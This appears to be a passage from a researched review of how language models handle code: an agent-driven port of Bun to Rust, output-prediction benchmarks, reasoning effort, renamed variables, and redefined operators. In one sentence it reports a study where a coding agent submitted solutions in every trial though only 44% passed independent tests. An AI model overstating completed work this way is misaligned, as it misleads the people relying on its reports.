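Tests make that possible, and dividing the work reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a job has 100 parts and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right in one pass is about 0.003%. If the agent could test only the finished product and had to start over after every failure, it would need about 38,000 attempts at the whole job on average. If it could test each part separately and redo only the ones that failed, it would need an average of about 111 attempts at single parts, compared with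 100 if it made no mistakes.

This assumes that the tests catch every error. If they miss a share m of the wrong parts, and the agent repeats a part until it passes, the chance that an accepted part is really right is

q = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

and the chance that the whole job is right is q¹⁰⁰. With p at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Wrong parts that the tests miss | Chance that an accepted part is right | Chance that all 100 parts are right |
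|---|---|---|
| All of them (no useful tests) | 90% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 33% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Only the errors that get past the tests still multiply, so better tests can improve a large job as much as a better model can. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success, which isn't true if the model misunderstands the task in the same way every time. In the experiments with rare languages, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly improved no matter how often it could run its programs.

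The Bun port followed this pattern closely. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) reports that Sumner's preparation for having a model rewrite Bun included a written translation guide and an analysis of *lifetimes*, meaning how long each piece of data stays in use. Rust programs often have to state lifetimes explicitly. The team tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest. Mistakes in the guide would have affected every file, so it made sense to find them early.

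*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, shows how the agents divided and checked the work. They split the program into 96 *crates*, the units that Rust compiles separately, and at first each crate only had to compile. Several agents worked at once and read the compiler's errors from a shared file. They made about 3,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, in the first three days. Later, agents used separate copies of the code for tasks such as fixing differences from the Zig version and reviewing security. They merged their work into the main version 276 times, and each kind of task was repeated until it met its goal.

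Compiling is a weak test of whether a program does the right thing, since a function that subtracts where it should add still compiles. The port therefore also needed Bun's existing tests, which check behavior. On May 9, Sumner announced that the Rust version passed 99.8% of them, as devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported, but he also said there was a "very high chance" that the team would throw the code away. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarized the project on his blog, notes that it also used adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in the work of others.

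The team kept the code. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company had a reason to present the project as a success. But Willison found a Bun version number in a copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release, which supports the claim that the new version was in use. Having many people use the code without noticing a change is also a demanding test, though it provides little evidence about rare errors.

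Splitting the work shortens the prompts as well as the lists of steps. An agent that translates one file needs the guide, the original file and perhaps a few related ones, but not the other half a million lines or a record of the other agents' work. As in RepoReasoner, the important thing is to choose the right material. This is easier in a port than in most jobs because the old program already shows which files depend on each other.

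A port is also unusually suitable in other ways. The old program specifies what every part of the new one must do, so an unsure agent can read the old code or run it. Bun also had a large set of tests before the project began. A team building something new has neither, and its agents may write tests that repeat their own misunderstandings. The team also can't rely on an agent to report that it has finished correctly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted a solution in every trial, but only 44% of its solutions passed independent tests.

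## Predicting what a program will output

A model can write a correct program without being able to work out what that program does with a particular input, because code adapted from a familiar solution is usually right. *Output prediction* tests the second ability by giving the model a program and an input and asking it to state the result without running the code. If the combination is new, the model has no stored answer to repeat and must apply the language's rules in some way.

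### CRUXEval

The standard test of this kind is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. The researchers had the model Code Llama 34B write 102,000 functions that use built-in operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, then ran them to record their outputs. They removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic or took long to run, and picked 800 of the rest at random. They thought a good programmer could solve each one in about a minute without taking notes.

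One function removes any "a"s from the end of a string and then any "e"s. With "xxxxaaee", the first step changes nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4, which could almost certainly have written this function itself, answered "xxxx", which would be right if the steps came in the opposite order.

GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and about 82% when it wrote out the steps first. Models that write better code tend to predict outputs better, unless special training has improved only one of the two skills. Further training on examples from stronger models turned Code Llama 34B into WizardCoder 34B and raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but brought no significant gain on CRUXEval. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* that when Meta trained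 a model on records of running programs, its CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9% while its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 18%.

Gu and colleagues defend testing models on output prediction by arguing that a good code model should understand code as a strong programmer does, though they grant that anyone who wants to know an output can run the program. Programmers also have to predict behavior when they cannot run the code, for example when a failure happened on a customer's machine.

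### Ten new inputs for each program

CRUXEval and its answers have been public since January 2024, so recent models may have seen them. GPT-5.2's training knowledge ends in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) therefore changed the test in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They changed each input but kept its type, then ran the program to get the new answer. They kept the 684 programs that ran without errors on ten new inputs. In other conditions, they changed the code, variable names or prompt wording.

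| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| The inputs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| The structure of the code | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| The names in the code | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| The prompt, with the original inputs | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

(The rows for structure and names cover a slightly larger set of programs, on which the unchanged scores were 97.2%, 99.2% and 99.2%.)

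Two of the three models did equally well on the original and new inputs, so the new ones can't be much harder. The third, GPT-5.2, lost almost 20 points on the new inputs. Eleven smaller open models scored between 12% and 67% on the original inputs, and their scores changed by less than three points on the new ones.

Someone who understands a program should be right about any input, so Spiess and colleagues also introduced a strict measure:

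strict score = (programs with every output right) / (all programs)

If GPT-5.2's errors on the new inputs were independent, its strict score would be 0.796¹⁰, or about 10%. The next table compares such estimates with the actual scores and includes one of the open models.

| Model | Accuracy on new inputs | Strict score if errors were independent | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 94% | 97% |
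| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 10% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 62.9% | 1% | 30% |

Every model did better than the estimate, so the errors cluster in particular programs. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on 56% of the programs. On the other 44%, it got an average of 4.6 out of ten outputs wrong, so it could usually predict some of those programs' outputs too. Because the errors cluster, they can't be slips that are equally likely on every program, but the clustering doesn't show whether the model misread the difficult programs or whether those programs required more steps.

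To measure the number of steps in a run, the researchers counted *decisions*, the points where the program checks whether to continue a loop or tests an "if" condition. The 14 models averaged 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. The decline was uneven, with 45% at five decisions and 48% at eleven to fifteen, and the overall correlation was weak. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite correlation, but it made only about 50 errors in all, too few to conclude much.

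### Rewritten code and a reworded prompt

For the structural changes, Spiess and colleagues swapped the two sides of an operation, exchanged blocks of code, turned "for" loops into "while" loops or added lines that never run. They checked that each program still gave the same output. They chose the new names from common ones in 50 popular Python projects, so they looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program.

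The most puzzling result came from the reworded prompt, which included instructions to pay attention to types and to report any error the program would raise. The programs and inputs were the published ones, yet GPT-5.2 fell to 76.2%. It scored 76.0% on the new inputs with the same prompt. GPT-5.2 therefore scored between 75% and 80% in every altered condition, and the 99.1% is the exception. Perhaps it normally solves a little over three quarters of such problems under these settings, and something about the exact published question raises its score to 99%.

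Memorized answers could explain the fall in accuracy, since recall also seemed to depend on wording in the numpy-100 pilot. But it would be odd for recall to depend so heavily on the instructions when the function and input below them were identical. An unnoticed difference in how the researchers ran the first condition could also explain the fall. The new prompt directly caused only a small part of it, by leading GPT-5.2 to predict errors for about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

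### Programs that stop with an error

Some altered inputs made a program crash or run forever. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these and checked whether the models named the right kind of error. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 named it correctly in 14.8% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models understand programs. The original prompt required the model to give the function's output as a plain value and nothing else, but a function that crashes has no output. After the researchers added one sentence and one example about errors, GPT-5.2 reached 80.6%, Gemini 98.2% and Nano 88.5%. The models could evidently recognize most of the errors, and the first scores largely reflect how literally they followed the required format. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, lists closer adherence to instructions among that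 model's improvements.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* supports the same conclusion. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 programs with 12 inputs each, including extreme values and inputs that break the program, such as text where it needs a number. The models were right 85–98% of the time across all input types.

### Was GPT-5.2 reasoning at all?

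Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model from August 2025, did much better on the new inputs than GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship from December. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that storing its parameters less precisely made it more robust.

The default settings offer a simpler explanation. The researchers ran all three models with their default API settings, to match how developers often work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", so it writes no reasoning before its answer unless the developer requests it. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, all OpenAI models before GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, default to medium effort. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro. The strict scores of 56%, 83% and 97% therefore came from models using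 no, medium and high reasoning effort, respectively.

GPT-5.2 couldn't easily make up for this in its visible answer because the prompt forbade extra output. For this setting, OpenAI instead recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering.

The three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that effort caused the ranking. Effort also doesn't explain GPT-5.2's 99.1% on the published questions, since the model presumably had the same setting there. Running GPT-5.2 on the new inputs with medium or high effort would help test the explanation, but Spiess and colleagues report no such run.

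### Missing and misleading names

A computer ignores the meaning of variable names, and a model that follows only the program's rules should too. One of GPT-4's failures on CRUXEval suggests that it did not. A function receives two texts called *prefix* and *s*, and removes *s* from the start of *prefix* if it appears there, which is the reverse of what the names imply. When *prefix* is "hymi" and *s* is a longer text that begins with "hymi", the function returns "hymi" unchanged, because the longer text can't be at the start of the shorter one. Even when it wrote out its steps, GPT-4 removed "hymi" from the longer text instead.

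Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested this more systematically. They chose 37 programs from ClassEval, a collection of larger Python programs, and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, all with fairly complicated branching. They renamed everything in four ways and asked four models to think step by step and predict the outputs. The table shows pass@1 on the contest solutions.

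| Model | Original | Numbered (var1, var2) | Look-alike strings | Words from another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

On the contest solutions, misleading names did the least damage for two of the models and only modest damage for the others, though they should have done the most if the models were taking a program's meaning from its names. Look-alike strings, long runs of nearly identical characters, lowered scores the most for all four models. People would also mix up variables with such names. The original names in these programs are typically about two characters long, so there was little meaning to lose, and much of the drop probably comes from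 the difficulty of keeping the new names apart. On ClassEval, where the original names are more descriptive, misleading ones lowered Qwen3-Coder's score from 92.6% to 83.7% but DeepSeek V3's only from 90.0% to 88.8%. With 37 programs, differences of a few points mean little.

Le and colleagues offer another explanation, that familiar names help a model retrieve a memorized output. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counting how often a model repeated the old output. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o repeated it 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick repeated it nine, five and three times, and DeepSeek V3 never did.

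As in the numpy-100 pilot, the repeated answers suggest recall, and here the names seem to have helped trigger it. But recall can't have contributed much to the scores, because misleading names nearly eliminated GPT-4o's repeated answers, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Names matter far more when a model has to explain what a program is for. After the researchers renamed everything in a Minesweeper game, GPT-4o no longer recognized the game and instead described, line by line, the updates to a grid. Its average score for summaries of whole ClassEval programs fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. Relying on names is more reasonable here, because a program's purpose is often recorded only in its names.

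### Right outputs with wrong steps

A correct prediction doesn't show how the model reached it. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model predicts a program's output correctly but is wrong about what happens during the run. They took 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and collected 255 programs that solve them in different ways. They also wrote 243 questions about what happens during a run, such as the value of a variable after the second pass through a loop. When scoring output predictions, they counted a problem only if the model was right about every version of the program on every test.

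| Model | All outputs right, direct answer | Questions about the run, direct answer | All outputs right, with steps | Questions about the run, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

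(The percentages for outputs fit a total of 91 problems, not 60, so the published description may be incomplete.)

Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and cite GPT-5's 84.6% and 19.0% as the main example. That is hard to accept because it would mean that the two models best at predicting outputs were by far the worst at following the run, and that Claude 3.7, which rarely got every output right, followed it three times as well as GPT-5. Some of the questions ask only whether a condition is true, so guessing would be right half the time, but o3 scored 10.5% on the questions that involve conditions. Scores that low suggest that the models often gave answers in a form the grader did not accept.

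With written steps, these five models all scored between 63% and 68%, however good they were at predicting outputs. Flawed questions could keep all their scores below a similar limit. One sample question refers to "step 22" of a recorded run, but a model that sees only the program may not know how the recording numbers its steps. So some of the remaining gap may also come from the test. CoRE's evidence on coding style has fewer such problems. Claude models predicted 94.1% of outputs for programs that Claude models had written and 85.8–91.2% for programs by other companies' models. For OpenAI's models, the difference was less than two points.

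A correct output with wrong intermediate values isn't always a sign of shallow processing either. In an example from Chen, Bucur and colleagues, a program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total after each character. If the string is "01" repeated 501 times, the program prints 251,502. The total after k repetitions is always k × (k + 1), so a reader who notices this can calculate 501 × 502 instead of working through 1,002 steps. That reader understands the program better than one who works through every step, but might still give the wrong total for a point partway through the run.

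*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, examines the steps that 16 models wrote when simulating HumanEval programs. A simulation counts as coherent if it follows the logic of running a program, even when its values are wrong. For example, a simulation that sets x to 2 and then enters a branch requiring x to be above 3 is incoherent.

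The models' simulations were coherent in 81.4% of cases, but only 46.9% of the coherent ones ended in the right output. So in about 43% of all cases, a model followed the program sensibly but still got the answer wrong, which looks more like slips in the details than ignorance of how programs run. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the strongest models but had the most incoherent simulations, mainly because they took shortcuts from the natural-language descriptions in HumanEval, which often let a model infer the output without following the code.

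The study also compared results on tests that take the same or different paths through a program. The models' consistency was random in 49% of cases and weak in another 45%. That fits GPT-5.2's record on the programs that were difficult for it, where it predicted the correct output for roughly half of the inputs.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Separating effort from ability requires comparing a model with itself. Chen, Bucur and colleagues did this for three models, using 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them contest solutions. In each case, the models had to predict, without tools, the output of a short run and a longer one, and then the values of several variables inside a loop and just after it. The table counts missing answers as wrong.

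| Model and reasoning effort | Short run | Long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
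| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Turning on reasoning tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, from 24.5% to 74.8%. A difference that large could easily explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 Nano on the new CRUXEval inputs. GPT-5.2's 79.6% is also poor evidence that it doesn't understand Python, because the score probably reflects what the model can do without reasoning. Models may well rely on patterns when they answer that way, so the same model could match patterns at one setting and reason about programs at another.

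Even with high effort, models made more errors on longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested four models with high effort on the same Python programs, using a short input and a long one. In 339 cases a model was right on the short input and wrong on the long one, while the reverse happened in 26 cases. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions and every other model answered none. Longer inputs also bring larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the only cause of the extra errors. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found no sign that errors increased with the amount of data a program had to keep track of.

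Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the errors that reasoning models make into nine categories. Most of these describe slips in applying rules the model has learned, such as miscalculating, skipping a line or misreading the input. One category covers gaps in knowledge, where the model is wrong about what a built-in function does, as Claude Sonnet 4 was about Python's method for splitting text. Giving the models help from a tool corrected 58% of the calculation errors.

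Low reasoning effort therefore explains the most dramatic failures better than lack of understanding, though long runs and little-known details of the programming language remain difficult even for a model that reasons at length. Developers who want a model to predict what code does should set the reasoning effort explicitly, because the default can drop from medium to none between two models from the same company. If the code contains long loops, running it is safer than relying on a model's prediction. Chen, Bucur and colleagues allowed up to an hour per answer at high effort, and the best model still got nearly a quarter of the long runs wrong.

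## Programs whose operators are given new meanings

A model can predict the output of ordinary Python because it has learned Python's rules from a huge number of examples. That doesn't show that it can follow rules it has only just read, so researchers test this by giving familiar symbols new meanings. If a prompt defines "+" as subtraction, a model that follows the definition will answer 5 for 7 + 2, while one that uses the usual meaning will answer 9. Wu and colleagues' ThonPy changed one rule, the numbering of list positions. Later tests change most of a language's *operators*, the symbols such as "+" and "<=" that combine or compare values.

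Programmers often encounter milder versions of this. In Python, "+" joins two lists end to end, but with NumPy arrays it adds the numbers in matching positions. Programmers can also create a new kind of object and make "+" do anything with it, including subtract.

### Swapped function names

An early test swapped the names of Python's built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays the object. If a program begins with `len, print = print, len`, each name calls the other function, so displaying the length of `x` requires `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` itself and then crash.

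Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from GitHub and added a line to each that swapped two built-in names. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong code the higher probability every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the gap was wider for larger models.

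This part of the test is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. They were only estimating which text would come next, and real programmers almost never write such a line, so the training data contains little information about what follows it. The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the version that looked normal, much as Codex-002 kept giving the old answers to reworded NumPy exercises.

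Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to fix this. However, some models of that period could set aside an operator's usual meaning for a single step. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the prompt contained two examples, "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7", followed by the problem 8 - 3. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 11, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5. A single question is weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping the new meaning through a whole program may be harder than applying it once.

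### One rule and a three-line program

To test that, researchers need to state the new meanings exactly. A *formal semantics* is a list of rules for what every part of a program does, precise enough that a computer can run programs by following them. In the *small-step* style, each rule covers the smallest possible piece of work. One rule replaces a variable with its current value. Another replaces a "+" expression with the sum of its two sides once both are numbers. To make "+" subtract, researchers change only the result of that second rule, from the sum to the first number minus the second.

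Here is a short program under the usual rules and under rules that swap "+" and "-".

| Line | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 7 + 2` | a is 9 | a is 7 − 2, or 5 |
| `b = a - 3` | b is 6 | b is 5 + 3, or 8 |
| `c = a + b` | c is 15 | c is 5 − 8, or −3 |

A model that ignores the new rules will output 15 for c, and one that applies them for two lines and then stops will output 13. A test that reports only accuracy counts both answers as equally wrong, although the second model is clearly using the rules.

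### Swapped operators and unknown symbols

*PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on a small C-like language with integers, conditionals and loops but no functions or arrays. Each prompt contained the language's grammar, its complete semantics, a program and one worked example. The model had to state the final value of every variable using only the given rules.

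The researchers wrote the semantics in two styles. One was a set of 78 small-step rules. The other used the K framework, a tool that builds a working interpreter from a language's rules, and needed only 36 because each K rule covers more work. They then changed the language in two ways:

- In the *swapped* version, operators traded meanings with their counterparts: "+" with "-", "*" with "/", "<" with ">", "==" with "!=", and "and" with "or".
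- In the *unknown-symbol* version, rare characters from an extinct alphabet, Caucasian Albanian, replaced the operators and keywords. The rules defined each character, and the programs did the same as before.

The models could evidently read the notation. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked them to match single rules with English descriptions, most models matched nearly all of them correctly, including the swapped rules. The table shows how often some of the models predicted every variable correctly on 162 short, human-written programs.

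| Model | K rules, usual | K rules, swapped | K rules, unknown symbols | Small-step, usual | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 21% | 72% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
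| Llama 3.3 70B, with steps | 75% | 3% | 56% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 29% | 4% | 12% | 25% | 5% | 12% |

Most models that could reason at length did much worse with swapped operators than with unknown symbols, although both versions require looking up new definitions. This is probably because a model has no learned meaning for a character that hardly ever appears in its training data, so it has to use the new definition. It has already learned a meaning for "+", and nothing in the line it is processing shows that this meaning has changed.

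Occasional lapses could explain some of these scores. A model that failed to apply the new meaning in 8% of operations would get more than half of all ten-operation programs wrong, so o3-mini could score 41% with K rules even if it followed them for most operations. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 3% is much harder to explain this way.

Writing out the steps didn't help the weaker models with swapped operators. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% with the usual K rules and from 12% to 56% with unknown symbols, but its score on swapped operators went from 4% to 3%. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested four models with both kinds of rules, and in seven of the eight comparisons, written steps scored slightly lower on swaps than direct answers. This makes sense if the model reads "+" as addition from the start, because written steps would then help it carry out the wrong calculation accurately and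 make the habitual answer more likely.

The style of the rules also mattered a great deal for some models. QwQ 32B scored 71% on swapped operators with the K rules but 7% with the small-step rules, although both sets described the same language. The model could therefore apply new meanings in place of the usual ones, but whether it did depended on how they were written. There are more small-step rules, which might make a changed one easier to overlook, but o3-mini did better with them than with the K rules, so the number of rules can't be the whole explanation.

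The models did make some use of the rules. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 84% when the prompt contained no semantics and 93–95% when it contained the usual semantics. It apparently used the rules to settle details, such as what happens to an undeclared variable, while still applying its own meaning of "+".

Each rare character takes up several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and could have lowered the scores for unknown symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues checked this by using symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens. Its score with small-step rules was 7.0%, about the same as the 8.4% it scored with the rare characters.

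The other feature is harder to assess because two versions of the paper describe it differently. According to an early version, the researchers transformed the programs along with the rules, but according to a later one, they left the program text unchanged. If the text stayed the same, the programs' behavior changed. One program adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8, using a loop that continues while a counter is "<=" 8. If "<=" now means "at least", the loop never starts. Other loops might never end. The swapped programs could then be easier or harder to run than the originals, apart from any conflict with the operators' usual meanings. Gemini scored 97–98% on them, so they were manageable whichever description is right.

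### Longer programs and complete traces

The short programs have a median of 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used 165 programs that a language model had translated from C++ contest solutions, and 165 from a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates random but valid code. The fuzzer's programs nest loops and conditions many levels deep, unlike anything a person would write. The table gives the results for the two strongest models. Where an entry has two numbers, there is one for each kind of rule.

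| Programs | Median length | Gemini 2.5 Pro, usual | Swapped | Unknown symbols | GPT-5 mini, usual | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
| Translated by a model | 106 lines | 94% | 85–87% | 91–93% | 95–96% | 65–76% | 86–90% |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 794 lines | 69% | 26–39% | 47–49% | 51–55% | 14–17% | 23% |

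On the fuzzer's programs, even Gemini fell from 69% to between 26% and 39% when the operators were swapped. But it also lost 20 to 22 points with unknown symbols, which had no old meaning to override. That is about half to three quarters of its loss from swapping, and the share was higher still for GPT-5 mini. So on very long programs, much of the difficulty seems to be applying any unfamiliar rules hundreds of times, and the habit of using the operators' usual meanings adds to it.

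The scoring is also strict, because one wrong variable fails the whole program. On the swapped fuzzer programs, Gemini got 53% of the variables right on average with the K rules and 71% with the small-step rules. A person reading "+" as "minus" and "<" as "greater than" through 800 lines of nested loops would probably make mistakes too, though the study did not test this.

An even harder task was to write out the complete *trace* of a short program. The model had to list, in order, the number of each rule applied and the value of every variable after each step. Only four of the 11 models got any whole trace right. Gemini did best, getting 25% of traces right under the K rules and 32–35% under the small-step rules.

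The length of the traces explains these low scores better than another failure to override habits would. The traces have a median of 20 steps, so even an error rate of 5% per step would spoil most of them. With small-step rules, Gemini produced 32% of traces correctly with the usual operators and 35% with swapped ones, so the swap did no harm.

Gemini also gave the right final values for nearly all of these programs, so it could work out what a program did without producing a perfect trace. It may have combined several small steps into one, as a person would. The missing steps matter to someone who wants to use a model as a debugger rather than just get the result.

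The version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, where "priors" are the expectations a model brings from training. The title is a fair description of most of the 11 models, but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the short programs, where it followed the swapped rules almost every time. Thimmaiah and colleagues acknowledge this and call such robustness rare, but how rare it looks depends on which models are tested, and four of the 11 had no reasoning training. One model that can do it is enough to show that language models aren't bound to the usual meaning of a symbol, though the results for the other ten are a good reason not to assume that a particular model will manage it.

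### Naming the broken rule

Because complete traces are so demanding, some of the same researchers designed a test with a much shorter answer. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a task in which the model reads the rules and a program and predicts whether the program will run successfully. If the model predicts an error, it must give the number of the rule that describes it.

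The test uses 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and five broken versions of each. The broken versions divide by zero, take a remainder after division by zero, use an undeclared variable, or contain a "break" or "continue" command outside any loop. The simplest mistakes look like `a = 3045 / 0`. The six possible answers (valid, or one of the five errors) are equally common, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

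Marinov and colleagues tested only open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the three strongest models' results on the human-written programs, again with both kinds of rules.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98–99% | 71–77% | 88–98% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | 99% | 78–79% | 89–91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | 97–99% | 78–81% | 68–72% |

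Across all the models, the median loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with unknown symbols, whereas in PLSemanticsBench swapped operators caused the larger loss. At first sight, this casts doubt on the idea that models find a familiar operator with a new meaning harder than a symbol they have no meaning for.

The design of the test probably explains the reversal. PrEx swaps the symbols in the programs as well as in the rules, so a division by zero now appears as `3045 * 0`. A model that reads "*" as multiplication will miss the error. But the other four errors look the same as before, because the swap doesn't affect the remainder operator, the loop commands or the declaration of variables. A model that ignored the swap could therefore miss every division by zero and still score about 83%, and no model scored above 81%. Unknown symbols, however, also replace "break" and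 "continue", so a model has to use the new definitions to recognize errors involving those commands.

So a capable model could be expected to score near 80% in PrEx with swapped operators even if it ignored their new meanings. Accuracy on division-by-zero errors fell under the swap, which is consistent with this. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the clearest case. With K rules, it scored 98% with unknown symbols, so it could look up definitions, but only 77% with swapped operators.

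In some of the other PrEx errors, the model understood the program but gave the wrong rule number. In one five-line program, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recognized a remainder after division by zero but gave the number of the next rule in the list, which is unrelated. Marinov and colleagues count that as wrong. Similar slips may account for some of the failed traces in PLSemanticsBench, where every rule number has to be right.

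### Newer models and different meanings of "not"

Neither of these studies includes a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence on such models concerns logic rather than arithmetic. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply a particular meaning of "not" when the prompt specifies one. Logicians use several meanings of "not", which lead to different conclusions when rules refer to each other in a circle.

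Suppose sensor A is faulty if sensor B is not, and B is faulty if A is not. There are two consistent possibilities, that only A is faulty or that only B is. Whether A is faulty then depends on the meaning in force:

- On a *credulous* reading the answer is yes, because A is faulty in at least one of the possibilities.
- On a *skeptical* reading it is no, because A isn't faulty in all of them.
- *Well-founded semantics* has a third value for such cases, "undefined".
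- Under the procedure that the programming language Prolog uses, the search for an answer goes around the circle forever.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, translated them into English and asked about each one under all four readings. They used dedicated logic programs to determine the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every question right. When the prompt specified no reading, the two models agreed on all 120 problems, which shows that they have a default, but they switched from it whenever the prompt specified a different reading.

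The older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three of the readings but scored 81% on the well-founded one. It usually identified the circle as undefined, but then treated "undefined" as "false" when deriving the consequences. Three open models, none of them recent, scored between 31% and 74%, and each changed its answer on more than half of the problems when the same rules appeared in a different order.

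The perfect scores are encouraging, but this is an easier kind of conflict than a "+" that subtracts. All four readings are well established in logic programming and were probably in the training data, so the models had to choose the right one from meanings they had already learned. The main problems were also all the same, fairly modest size. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on short programs with swapped operators too, and its accuracy dropped only on long ones. Newer models very likely do better than Gemini on long programs, but we can't tell from the logic problems by how much.

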